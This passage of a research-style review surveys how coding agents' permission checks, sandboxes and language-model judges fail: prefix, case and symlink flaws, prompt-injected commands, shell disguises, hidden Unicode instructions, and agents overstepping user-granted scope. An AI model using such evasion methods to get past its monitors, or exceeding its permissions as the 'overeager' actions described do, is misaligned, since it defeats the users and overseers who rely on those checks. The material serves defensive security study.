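The most developed argument for strict parsing is called language-theoretic security. It treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, which is a precisely defined set of strings. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) advises programmers to "be definite about what you accept" and to generate the parser from the language's grammar. The program should determine whether the whole input is valid before it acts on any of it. *Shotgun parsers in the cross-hairs*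 (Bratus and Patterson, 2012) calls the common alternative a "shotgun parser", in which checks are scattered through the code that processes the input.

How well this works depends on the complexity of the language:

- Regular languages are the simplest. A program can check them from left to right with a fixed amount of memory, as with a date that must have four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits.
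- Context-free languages allow nesting to any depth, such as brackets inside brackets. A check designed for regular languages can't keep track of them.
- In context-sensitive languages, the meaning of one part can depend on another part far away. A field that gives the length of what follows is an example.
- For some still more complex languages, no program can decide correctly for every input whether it is valid.

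Sassaman and colleagues recommend regular languages, or at most context-free ones without length fields. A program that misreads a length is likely to misread everything after it, as happens in request smuggling. But Kettle considers HTTP/2 the solution to request smuggling, and it also uses length fields. HTTP/2 gives the length of each piece of a message as a fixed-size binary number, so the many ways of writing such a length in HTTP/1.1 were probably more to blame than length fields themselves. This would fit Brömme's view that fixed-size whole numbers are low risk.

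Simple languages also make it easier to prove that two parsers agree. For two regular languages, a program can always determine whether they contain the same strings. For context-free languages in general, no program can. Testing can still find differences, as the HTTP Garden did, but it can't show that none remain. (Even parsers that accept the same strings may give them different meanings, as with day-first and month-first dates.)

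#### The case for tolerance

In *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, Allman (2011), who wrote the mail program Sendmail, defends tolerance in moderation. He gives the example of a message format with a spare field that senders must set to zero. If receivers ignore the field, a later version can use it without breaking old programs, but if every old program insists on a zero, the new version will be almost impossible to introduce. Strict programs can also misapply the standard, as when websites refuse email addresses that contain a "+", which the standard allows.

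Allman accepts that tolerance causes problems. Senders that break the rules go unnoticed, and every new program can end up having to support their mistakes. Web browsers accepted so many badly written pages that the bad forms became a standard of their own. Allman would be very strict with security data, such as the certificates used to check digital signatures, because an unexpected character there may be part of an attack.

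Sassaman and colleagues agree with much of this but reply that moderation is possible only in simple formats. They point out that an early standard told programs to accept technical errors only "where the meaning is still clear", which rules out guessing. Another standard, from 1989, gives an unknown error code as an example of what a program should tolerate. The code occupies a field of fixed size, so a program that doesn't recognize it can still read the rest of the message correctly. An unclear length is different because it determines how the program divides up everything after it.

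This distinction is useful, and Allman's spare field also passes the test, but passing isn't quite enough for security. Two programs can divide a message in the same way and still do different things if one ignores a field and the other acts on it.

The Internet Architecture Board addressed this dispute in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023). Thomson and Schinazi credit tolerance with helping the early internet grow, but argue that the problems it causes accumulate. Once most programs accept an error, every new program has to accept it too, whereas if most programs are strict, a new one that breaks the rules fails immediately, so its developers notice and fix it. They therefore prefer keeping standards and software up to date over working around other programs' mistakes. Some devices don't allow the software updates this requires. The board's approval was broad but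 not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that the advice fits every situation.

Thomson and Schinazi also describe a form of tolerance that avoids much of the conflict. A standard can allow several ways of writing the same thing if it defines exactly what each one means and how to handle errors. For example, the networks that make up the internet exchange routes through a protocol called BGP, whose original standard required a program to reset the connection after an invalid update. Many programs did something milder, such as dropping only the affected route. A new standard in 2015 adopted the milder practice with precise rules for each kind of error, so that programs could be lenient in the same way.

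By contrast, under some interpretations of the robustness principle, a receiver should process a faulty message according to what the sender probably meant. Thomson and Schinazi say that tolerating unexpected input in this way is no longer always considered best practice. An equivalence judge that accepts arguments "up to formatting" also relies on probable meaning. It has no grammar to compare with the tool's parser, so a developer can only test it on examples.

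## Have these bugs returned in agents' rule-based checks?

These bugs have returned in agents, and some of the new cases closely resemble the old ones. Since July 2025, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which lists known software flaws by CVE number, has published records of agents whose checks compared only the start of a path, mishandled capital letters or overlooked symbolic links. In every case the faulty check was ordinary code, not a language model.

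### Old flaws in new products

Anthropic's Filesystem server lets an agent access files in folders the user has approved. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* (2025), it could also give access to files outside those folders if their path began with the same characters as an approved folder's path. MITRE's Java example would have had this flaw without its final slash. A month later, NVD's *CVE-2025-54794 Detail* (2025) attributed a similar flaw in Claude Code to "prefix matching instead of canonical path comparison". To exploit it, an attacker needed a folder with a matching prefix on the victim's disk and a way to add text to the agent's context.

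Claude Code had the same flaw in how it checked websites. It fetched pages from a few trusted sites without asking the user, and it recognized those sites by the start of the domain name, as NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail* explains. The end of a domain name determines who controls it, so anyone could put a trusted name in front of their own domain and pass the check.

Siddhant Kalgutkar, a security engineer, found the flaw after noticing that the agent asked permission for some sites and not for others. Praetorian's *The Security Horizon of Agentic AI* describes a test in which planted instructions made the agent send data to his server without the user's consent. Kalgutkar was surprised that a company like Anthropic had missed the flaw and looked further. He found that other researchers had already reported the same mistake in the Filesystem server. He suspects that AI coding assistants spread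 such patterns through a company's software, but gives no evidence that this happened at Anthropic.

The flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is almost the same as the Git bug of 2014. Cursor protected its sensitive settings files with a case-sensitive check, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59944 Detail* (2025). On a file system that ignores case, an agent under prompt injection could change a protected file and let the attacker run code. The reported fix is sensible for a blocklist. According to the security company Lakera, Cursor now normalizes the path and ignores case when comparing it.

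Symbolic links have bypassed these checks more than once. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, records that the Filesystem server followed links out of its approved folders. Claude Code lets users write deny rules for files that the agent must not open, but OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) describes how it could reach such a file through a link. Four months later, NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026) reported that Claude Code could still do this. Either the first repair missed a case or a later change undid it. The second flaw has a severity score of only 2.3 out of 10, whereas the three prefix flaws score between 7.1 and 7.7.

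PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, matched commands to earlier approvals too coarsely. It asked the user before running a command and remembered the answer, but NVD's *CVE-2026-56074 Detail* (2026) explains that it stored only the tool's name. Approval for one harmless command therefore covered every later command in the session. PraisonAI also passed all of the user's environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys, to each command. GitLab's *PraisonAI* (2026) points out that an agent under prompt injection could have sent them to an attacker.

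In the notation of canonical forms, PraisonAI's K reduced each call to the name of its tool. If r is the call the user approved and c a later one, then

K(c) = K(r), although T(c) ≠ T(r)

A copy of the advisory in Corgea's *PraisonAI* includes a suggested repair that stores a hash of the arguments with each approval. The code sorts the arguments by name before hashing them, so their order doesn't matter, but changing any value triggers a new approval prompt. The suggestion applies only to tools rated "critical". In July 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-60087 Detail* (2026) described the same flaw in PraisonAI, with file writes as the danger. A repair limited to critical tools could explain why the flaw was reported again, though NVD gives no reason.

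Updates have fixed all nine flaws:

| Old class | Product and record | Version with the fix | Record published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix comparison | Filesystem server, CVE-2025-53110 | 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01 | July 2025 |
| Prefix comparison | Claude Code, CVE-2025-54794 | 0.2.111 | August 2025 |
| Prefix comparison | Claude Code, CVE-2026-24052 | 1.0.111 | February 2026 |
| Letter case | Cursor, CVE-2025-59944 | 1.7 | October 2025 |
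| Symbolic links | Filesystem server, CVE-2025-53109 | 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01 | July 2025 |
| Symbolic links | Claude Code, CVE-2025-59829 | 1.0.120 | October 2025 |
| Symbolic links | Claude Code, CVE-2026-25724 | 2.1.7 | February 2026 |
| Over-coarse equality | PraisonAI, CVE-2026-56074 | 1.5.128 | June 2026 |
| Over-coarse equality | PraisonAI, CVE-2026-60087 | 1.6.78 | July 2026 |

### Commands that change after the check

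Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, the program that runs text commands on a computer. A shell command is harder to check than a file path because the shell interprets the text before running it, for example by removing quotation marks and replacing variable names with their values. A check that examines only the original text has the same flaw as IIS had in October 2000, when it checked a path before decoding it. In June 2026, the security company Adversa AI reported in *GuardFall* that ten of eleven popular open-source agents left the boundary between agent and shell open to attack.

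The longest public record concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, use a browser and answer messages for a user. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 advisories that researchers filed against it in eleven weeks. Of these, 77 concerned the layer that decides which commands may run. The paper traces these 77 to a single assumption, that software can identify a command by analysing its text. The assumption fails in several unrelated ways. For instance, some programs accept shortened forms of their options, so a check that looks for the full forms misses the shortened ones.

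The problem also arises when a person has to approve the command. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, lists four flaws in OpenClaw's approval system, each caused by a different mismatch between the command shown to the user and the command that ran. Even a user who read the request carefully could approve one command and get another. According to *ASTELD*, no agent system formally specifies what a correct approval is, which makes it hard even to test for such mismatches.

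An even larger group of advisories, 119, concerned the messaging apps through which people reach OpenClaw. Suwansathit and colleagues found that one recurring cause was identifying senders by details that can change on the messaging platform. The same detail could then stand for different people at different times, as with Thaler's two Bobs. These advisories suggest that this failure is common in practice, although Brömme found few examples in the literature of one code that stands for several objects.

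### How ParseGap measured the checks

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counts 171 public advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass approval of shell commands. OpenClaw accounts for 113 of them and ten mainstream coding agents for the other 58. This doesn't mean OpenClaw is twice as unsafe as the other ten combined, because advisories cover only the flaws that somebody looked for and reported, and OpenClaw's sudden popularity attracted unusual attention from security researchers.

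Li therefore also tested eight production coding agents directly, in versions from November 2026. Li ran each command through the agent's own unmodified check, then in a real shell on an isolated system with no network, where monitors recorded the programs it started and the lasting changes it made to files. Li counted a violation only if the check allowed the command and the command did something the policy prohibited.

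Li tested the safety condition for argument checks directly by running the command and observing T(v), what the tool does with a value, instead of predicting it. The method also excludes strange-looking commands that do nothing harmful, as Akhavani and colleagues did in their firewall tests.

The main policy was read-only. The agent could use a list of programs for inspecting files and code, but it could not change files or start programs outside the list. (Reading private files did not count as a violation, so the test says nothing about leaks.) Six sets of test commands contained 4,174 that broke this policy, including some duplicates between sets. From the violations Li identified 17 separate root causes:

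| Root cause | Number |
|---|---|
| The check and the shell parse the command differently | 7 |
| The check misses an effect of a program's arguments, its settings or the redirection of its output | 5 |
| A sandbox or a danger rating fails | 2 |
| The agent is permissive by default when it runs unattended | 2 |
| One permission rule wrongly overrides another | 1 |

Fewer than half are parser differentials. Li reported the new flaws to the developers on 22 November 2026 and is withholding the details for 90 days while they prepare fixes.

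### Where the verdict and the effect part ways

Li locates the violations at three boundaries. The seven parser differentials belong to the parse boundary, where the check and the shell split the text into different commands or words. At the utility boundary, they split it the same way, but the utility (a small program that the shell runs) does something the check did not account for. The confinement boundary concerns the sandbox, an environment in which the operating system blocks certain actions. A violation occurs there when an approved command has an effect that the user's chosen sandbox setting would have prevented.

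#### Parse

One set of tests used 405 commands built from combinations of shell grammar. Three agents allowed between 44% and 56% of them, while the other five allowed between 1.5% and 4%. Two of those three relied on fairly simple text processing. The third had a full parser, but Li attributes much of its poor result to a permission rule that could override the parser's warning.

A better parser helps, but it can have its own bugs. Two of the agents used versions of the same open-source parser, and a defect in it caused both to miss a second command. A rule that explicitly banned that command had no effect because the command never reached the check. A third-party library had exposed Spotify in a similar way.

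Fixes also seem to spread slowly between products. Li replayed 33 attacks from published advisories, and each of the eight checks allowed between 2 and 21 of them.

#### Utility

Even a perfect parser doesn't help at this boundary. Suppose an office agent may use a calendar tool freely because the tool is supposed to only display appointments. The tool also has an optional field for an email address and, if the agent fills it in, sends the schedule there. The check and the tool read the same characters, but the check allows the call as a harmless request because it doesn't recognize that the address makes the tool send an email.

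Many programs for inspecting files normally only display text, but with certain arguments or settings they can also write to a file or start another program. The developers of a check may approve such a program by name because of its normal use and overlook these features.

Li tested this with 55 commands that used only approved programs. Every one of the eight checks allowed some of them:

| Agents | Commands allowed, out of 55 |
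|---|---|
| Best agent | 9 |
| Second-best agent | 20 |
| Other six | 39 to 47 |

In 18 of the 55, the approved program started another program. Seven of the agents allowed between seven and 16 of these. (Li has no separate figure for the eighth.)

The second-best agent had hand-written guards for 15 particular programs. Such guards are mostly blocklists, and a blocklist has to include every harmful argument. Another agent did well on grammar, allowing only 12 of the 405 commands, but allowed 39 of the 55 here. An early version of ShellPlan, Li's own defence, allowed 32 before Li added specifications of each program's permitted arguments.

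Asking the user more often did not solve the problem either. The two best agents checked with the user on roughly 11% and 17% of 161 harmless read-only commands, while most of the others did so on fewer than 4%. But the agent that asked most often, on roughly 23%, was the one that allowed 39 of the 55, so it had many false rejections without being much safer at this boundary.

The underlying mistake resembles PraisonAI's. A check that approves a program by name treats all calls to that program as the same, although their effects differ. Canonicalizing the text first wouldn't help, because the text isn't disguised. The check has to take into account what each argument does.

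This also matters for tool calls in JSON. They separate the names of arguments from their values, which removes much of the parsing that goes wrong in a shell command, but the JSON doesn't specify what the tool will do with a value.

#### Confinement

A sandbox can limit the damage when a check is wrong. One of the eight agents had a read-only sandbox that, when tested alone, prevented all lasting file changes in the 55 utility cases. But when a command matched the user's list of allowed programs, the agent also switched the sandbox off. This happened in 39 of the 55 cases, including live runs in which the user had explicitly chosen read-only mode.

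The user had written the allow rules to avoid being asked about harmless commands, and didn't know that they also turned off the second barrier, the sandbox. A sandbox can limit damage, as file permissions did for IIS and Apache, but only if the check can't turn it off.

### Whether the flaws matter in a running agent

A flaw in a check does harm only if the agent sends a command that exploits it, so Li ran the complete agents with two frontier models and directly asked them to carry out prohibited actions. At least one attempt succeeded for each of the 16 combinations of agent and model, though in two of them the agent's permissive default would have allowed the action anyway.

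In the trials where the user had set restrictions, 32 of 33 attempts succeeded with one model and 24 of 33 with the other. The check blocked the command as written in only two of the ten failures. In six, the model made no shell call, and in the other two it reworded the command in a way that triggered a request for approval.

The prompts asked for the actions openly, so these rates don't show how often an attacker would succeed. A smaller experiment came closer to a real attack by planting the instructions in a project's introductory file, which two of the agents read. All nine attempts succeeded with the first model, but only three of nine did with the second. The checks were the same, so the difference came from the models. A user who relies on a model to refuse such instructions may lose that protection by switching models.

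### Why the record says little about language-model judges

All of these flaws are in checks that ordinary code performs. None of the public cases described here involves an equivalence judge that accepted a wrong value as "the same up to formatting". That is weak evidence that such judges are safe, since Agent-Sentry, ToolFence and PACT don't use one for that comparison and few may be in use. The judges' errors may also be harder to record, because a typical CVE entry describes a defect that a particular version fixes, while a language model may accept a value once and reject it the next time.

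It is also unclear whether the evidence favors checking by a language model. A language model reads the whole command, so a faulty parser can't hide part of it unless the system parses the text first. It may also have learned from a manual that an inspection program can write files, a fact the developers of a rule forgot. But it doesn't follow the shell's grammar exactly, and nobody can correct it as precisely as Cursor's developers corrected their comparison of file names.

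Li compared the gates with one language-model judge, but that judge assessed whole commands, not whether two values were equivalent. The percentages for the rule-based checks also can't be used directly as a baseline for an equivalence judge, because Li chose many of the commands for being likely to cause trouble. A fair comparison would need argument values chosen with the same intent.

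## Do language-model judges see through disguised commands?

In published tests, language-model judges catch most disguised commands, far more than a simple list of forbidden patterns does. The judges may be working out what the commands do, or they may be blocking them because they look odd, and most of the tests can't distinguish between the two.

A disguised command is written in an unusual way but has the same effect, much as a percent-encoded web address still points to the same file. The judges in these tests decide whether a command is dangerous, not whether a value equals an approved one.

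### Fifty dangerous commands in five disguises

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, took 50 dangerous shell commands and disguised each in five ways. They ran the resulting 250 commands past several checks. One was a list of 22 patterns typical of dangerous commands. Another was a judge built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model for programming. Its prompt listed kinds of harm, such as destroying files or exposing passwords, and asked for one word, safe or dangerous. CARE itself, the system they were proposing, consists mostly of ordinary code. The table shows the share of dangerous commands that each one caught:

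| Class of disguise | Pattern list | Judge | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual spacing | 54% | 94% | 90% |
| Text split across variables | 48% | 98% | 90% |
| Commands nested inside commands | 46% | 100% | 92% |
| Escapes and encodings | 24% | 100% | 84% |
| Wrappers around the command | 24% | 100% | 98% |
| All five | 39.2% | 98.4% | 90.8% |

The pattern list does badly because it searches the text as written, before the shell has interpreted it.

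The judge did much worse on CARE's ordinary test set, which has 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. It caught only 67.3% of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 11.3% of the safe ones. CARE caught 75.9% and wrongly blocked 0.9%.

A disguise is unlikely to make a command easier to understand. The judge may have caught a larger share of the disguised commands because it flagged the disguise itself, or because the 50 commands were more blatant to begin with. The pattern list's results support the second explanation, at least in part. The list cannot detect oddness in general, yet it also caught a larger share of the disguised commands than of the ordinary ones (39.2% against 17.3%).

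Liu and colleagues paired the disguised commands with 250 harmless ones, and the judge wrongly blocked 25.2% of the harmless ones. These came from a pool in which about a third of the commands look risky but aren't. None of the 250 was disguised, so the test can't show whether the judge would also have blocked harmless commands in disguise.

Most commands are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can block many of them. If 1% of 10,000 commands are dangerous, CARE would miss 24 of them and block about 90 harmless ones, by the paper's own estimate. By the same calculation, the judge would miss 33 and block about 1,100 harmless ones.

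#### How CARE reads a command

CARE converts each command to a canonical form before scoring it. It removes wrappers, tidies quotation marks and escapes, decodes encoded text up to a fixed limit and undoes simple disguises such as split-up words. The rules run in a set order, in a single pass, and never execute any part of the command. Each rule is idempotent, the property that Spotify's name conversion was supposed to have. CARE also keeps the original text so later steps can search both versions.

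A parser then splits the canonical form into its parts, and CARE gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. They cover the kind of program it runs, the files it touches, any match with 139 known attack patterns, and its structure. The total is a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. If the score falls in between, CARE blocks the command when one piece of evidence is strong enough and otherwise sends it to a language-model judge, which must answer "dangerous" when unsure. The structure score measures features that are common in disguised commands, such as nesting. It adds at most 0.1, so it can't get a command blocked by itself. If the parser fails on a command that contains a high-risk word, CARE blocks the command without scoring it.

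CARE uses the canonical form only for the check, and the shell runs the original command. CARE therefore still depends on undoing each disguise the way the shell does, and it missed 16% of the commands that used escapes or encodings.

The judge inside CARE had mixed results. In the ordinary test set, it ruled on 23 commands and released three, all harmless file transfers. Liu and colleagues also had a Qwen3-Coder model write 600 commands from descriptions of attacks. With no guard, 74.8% ran successfully in an isolated system. CARE's code alone cut this to 37.3%, but adding the judge raised it to 52.5%, because the judge released commands that the code had rightly stopped. The judge was the same model that wrote the commands, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the two may share habits of phrasing.

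### Ninety attacks on running agents

Li, whose tests exposed the flaws in eight coding agents' checks, also compared a language-model judge with two other defences in running agents. The judge was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running on a remote server. The other defences were the rule-based check from Roo Code, one of the eight agents, and Li's own ShellPlan, which interprets a command once and runs exactly that interpretation. Ten language models each attempted nine stealthy attack tasks and ten harmless tasks. Nobody was available to approve commands, so any command that needed approval failed.

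| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, out of 90 | 95% confidence interval | Harmless tasks completed, out of 100 | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 58.7% to 77.5% | 93 | 0 ms |
| Rule-based check | 56 | 51.9% to 71.5% | 84 | 2.1 ms |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 3.1% to 13.8% | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 0% to 4.1% | 74 | 1.3 ms |

The rule-based check hardly helped. The judge stopped most attacks and interfered with harmless work less than ShellPlan did, but it added about six seconds to each task. The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the 90 runs come from ten models attempting the same nine tasks.

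At a rate of six successes in 90, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

### The judge in Claude Code

The most widely used check of this kind may be Claude Code's auto mode, where a language model replaces the user's approval of each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

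The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could sway it toward a bad decision, or the tool results, which could contain instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. A separate program scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent. Without the tool results, the classifier can't trace where values came from. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

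The classifier's prompt instructs it to judge an action by its real effect, not its surface text. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess what the script does.

The check has two stages. The first is instructed to err towards blocking and gives a quick yes or no. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reads the same prompt with a different final instruction and reasons step by step before answering.

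| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Many of the 1,000 synthetic attempts used obfuscation, so the classifier's 5.7% miss rate suggests that it can often detect disguised attempts. Anthropic gives no separate miss rate for these.

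In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed, for example by using a password it happened to find. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, which better reading of commands wouldn't fix.

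An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The classifier's miss rate was well above Anthropic's figure, largely because the agent could do damage through file edits that the classifier did not check.

#### Results from August 2026

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

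Auto mode clearly does better than a tired user by this measure, but it still let through 116 commands that were meant to be obvious. The testers may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own files.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After seeing some of them, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

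Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average without auto mode, so this test provides little evidence about the classifier. Later in August, Willison (2026) discussed a successful attack on auto mode. In a few runs of that attack, the check blocked the agent's attempt to stop the malware.

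### Understanding or suspicion?

Let D be a disguise that leaves a command's effect unchanged, so that T(D(c)) = T(c), and let J(c) be the judge's verdict on command c. A judge that works out what commands do should give the same verdict with and without the disguise:

J(D(c)) = J(c)

To see through disguises, a judge must recognize harmless commands as well as dangerous ones. A judge that merely distrusts odd writing would block both kinds when they are disguised. Distinguishing it from a judge that understands the commands requires a test with disguised harmless commands, which CARE's test did not include.

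The closest evidence comes from detectors that look for malicious code in packages, the ready-made software that programmers download from public collections. Harmless packages can contain disguised code too, because some honest developers disguise their code to make it harder to copy. Guo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, disguised 1,041 malicious and 1,019 harmless packages with a tool that replaces names with random characters, rearranges the order of operations and encodes text.

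Two models from the same developer made opposite errors. GPT-4o flagged 62% of the disguised harmless packages as malicious, while GPT-4o-mini missed 85% of the disguised malicious ones, compared with about 4% in an undisguised set. Guo and colleagues write that GPT models "treat obfuscation itself as malicious" when names are randomized. That fits GPT-4o's results, but GPT-4o-mini seems to have failed to identify what the disguised code did.

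Another detector in the study, SocketAI, has models analyse a package's files in three steps. It caught 87% of the malicious packages in both the plain and the disguised set, but its published scores imply that its false-alarm rate rose from 6.5% to about 19%. Judged only on the malicious packages, SocketAI would appear unaffected by disguise.

These models are now old, but the problem persists. In *CASHEWS*, Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026) call such false alarms common. They describe a harmless package with more than 5,000 downloads a week that a model flagged merely because it contained encoded code. They also cite a test by Wyss and colleagues in which a disguised program that only prints "Hello, World!" consistently raised a false alarm.

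*AttackonCTF* (2026) found something similar in hardware designs. One detector looked for flaws by comparing an altered design with the original. When the alterations changed the design's form as much as possible without changing its function, the detector found 54.3% of the real flaws, down from 83.3%. Its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 15.5% because it reported many flaws that didn't exist. An equivalence judge also compares two texts that may differ only in form, although a date or an address is far simpler than a hardware design.

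However, a model can evidently judge much disguised code by its behaviour when the system directs it to. Guo and colleagues' own system retrieves descriptions of past attacks and has a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, assess what the code does. It missed only 28 of the 1,041 disguised malicious packages, though its false-alarm rate rose from 0.5% to about 4%.

Larger models also handle disguised code better. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) were markedly unstable, while larger ones were more resilient, with diminishing returns as size increased. Size doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. In a small test of 40 functions reported in *Digital Camouflage* (2025), three leading models of that year often misclassified code after a compiler had disguised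 it.

Removing the disguise before the model judges a file seems to help. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues built a program that decodes a file layer by layer, until it finds nothing more to decode or reaches a limit, and then passes a shortened version to the model. This reduced the share of malware that went undetected by up to 18.6 percentage points. Much of the gain may come from the shortening, since the test files were very large and detectors often skipped them or cut them off.

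Being suspicious of odd-looking commands doesn't help a judge catch a disguise that looks ordinary. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that misleading names in code can lead both people and models to confident wrong answers. An attacker could exploit this by choosing innocent-looking names. Li's commands that misuse an approved program are similarly hard to catch because their spelling is normal.

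Judges probably rely on both understanding and suspicion, in proportions that vary with the model and the prompt. Auto mode may be an example. Its first stage missed 18 of the 1,000 synthetic attempts and the full system missed 57, so the second stage's more careful reading let through 39 attempts that the first stage's quick, suspicious reading had correctly flagged.

### What a model receives instead of letters

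Look-alike and invisible characters are a special case because people can't spot them by eye. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" on most screens but has a different Unicode number.

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. In an example from Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, "Hello World" takes two tokens, while a shorter string of random-looking characters takes six. Replacing one letter of a familiar word with a foreign lookalike is likely to break the word into rarer pieces too, so the model may receive quite different input even though a person sees no change.

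Models differ in whether they still recognize a disguised word. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested RoBERTa, a small classifier that detects text written by AI. Replacing 20% of the characters with look-alikes cut its detection rate from 100% to 59%. Replacing just 5%, or about 14 characters per text, let 13% of the samples escape detection. This is probably because the classifier had learned statistics about common tokens, which the look-alikes turned into rare ones.

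General language models seem to handle such changes more easily. In *TokSuite* (2025), which compares models with different tokenizers, look-alike letters in English text reduced accuracy by only 11% on average. Invisible characters barely affected accuracy in Chinese but reduced it by 24% in Farsi, where some of them are normally used to control how letters join.

Invisible characters can also carry a whole message. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, hid short instructions in trivia questions and counted how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed them. Without tools or a hint that a message was there, the models followed it at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run code and had a description of the encoding, they followed it 98% to 100% of the time in the most susceptible cases.

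The two developers' models also differed in what they could decode. With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the messages in one encoding and almost none in a second. Claude Opus 4 followed between 48% and 68% of the messages in the first encoding and all of them in the second. Graves suspects that differences in tokenizers and training data explain this. A judge from one developer could therefore miss a message that an agent from another can read.

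Graves measured whether models obeyed the hidden text, but a model could notice the odd characters without obeying the text. A judge that noticed them could refuse the value without decoding anything, if it had been instructed to treat odd characters as a reason to refuse.

### Telling a judge to ignore formatting

Some guards treat disguise itself as a warning sign. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes a guard that uses code to check shell commands for signs of disguise and rates the level of disguise as none, low, medium or high. At medium or high, the user must approve the command even if no other rule flags it. This probably causes few false alarms, because an honest agent seldom has a reason to disguise a command.

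An equivalence judge told to accept values "up to formatting" gets nearly the opposite instruction. If judges catch disguised commands partly because the commands look odd, telling a judge to ignore unusual writing makes it more likely to miss them. This is an inference, because none of these tests gave a judge that instruction.

Two results suggest that a judge's performance depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. In auto mode, the prompts for the two stages differ only in their final instruction, yet the full system missed three times as many synthetic attacks as the first stage alone. The second stage also reasons before answering, so the wording may not explain all of the difference. Careful tuning of the prompt also made Agent-Sentry's judge much better at blocking attacks.

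A capable model might not need the suspicion. Unlike the judges of dangerous commands, it also has a reference value to compare with. A designer could list the formatting differences it is allowed to ignore instead of leaving the term undefined.

Understanding a disguised value isn't always enough when checking tool arguments. A shell undoes the disguise before it runs a command, so a judge that does the same arrives at the right meaning. But a mail system does not turn a Cyrillic letter in an address back into a Latin one. If a judge mistakes a look-alike address for the approved recipient's, as a person would, the message goes to someone else.

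## How well do language models judge that two values are equivalent?

A model that spots disguised commands may still be poor at telling whether two values mean the same thing. In published tests, language models judge equivalence well for simple values, such as two whole numbers, but much less well when the match has to be worked out. They also tend to accept a value that appears in the text they receive, even if it is wrong. This is a weakness in a model used as a guard, because an attacker may have written some of that text.

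### Five routes to a correct value

Ma and colleagues tested seven models that judge tool arguments one at a time. Five are open language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and the other two, CLM and Jev, return a probability instead of text. Each judge received the user's request, any recent tool calls and their results, a description of the argument and the proposed value. It then scored how likely the value was to be correct, from 0 to 1. The input included no separate reference value, so if the user asked for 5 March and the agent proposed "2026-03-05", the judge had to find "5 March" in the request and match it to the proposed date.

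The team sorted the values with text-matching rules, using the first rule that applied:

| Route | What the value matches |
|---|---|
| Visible | Text in the conversation that the judge receives |
| History only | Text from the task that the judge doesn't receive, for example because it was in the missing part of a long search result |
| Format | Text from the task after a simple conversion of capitals, spacing, dates, numbers or true/false values |
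| Default | A default in the tool's schema |
| No source | None of these |

Let A(p) be the share of correct values on route p that a judge accepts. The derivation gap is the difference from visible values:

gap(p) = A(visible) − A(p)

A gap of 20 points means, for example, that the judge accepts 80% of the correct visible values but only 60% of the correct values on the other route. The judges used the scale from 0 to 1 very differently, so Ma and colleagues set each judge's threshold at the score where it accepted 80% of all correct values.

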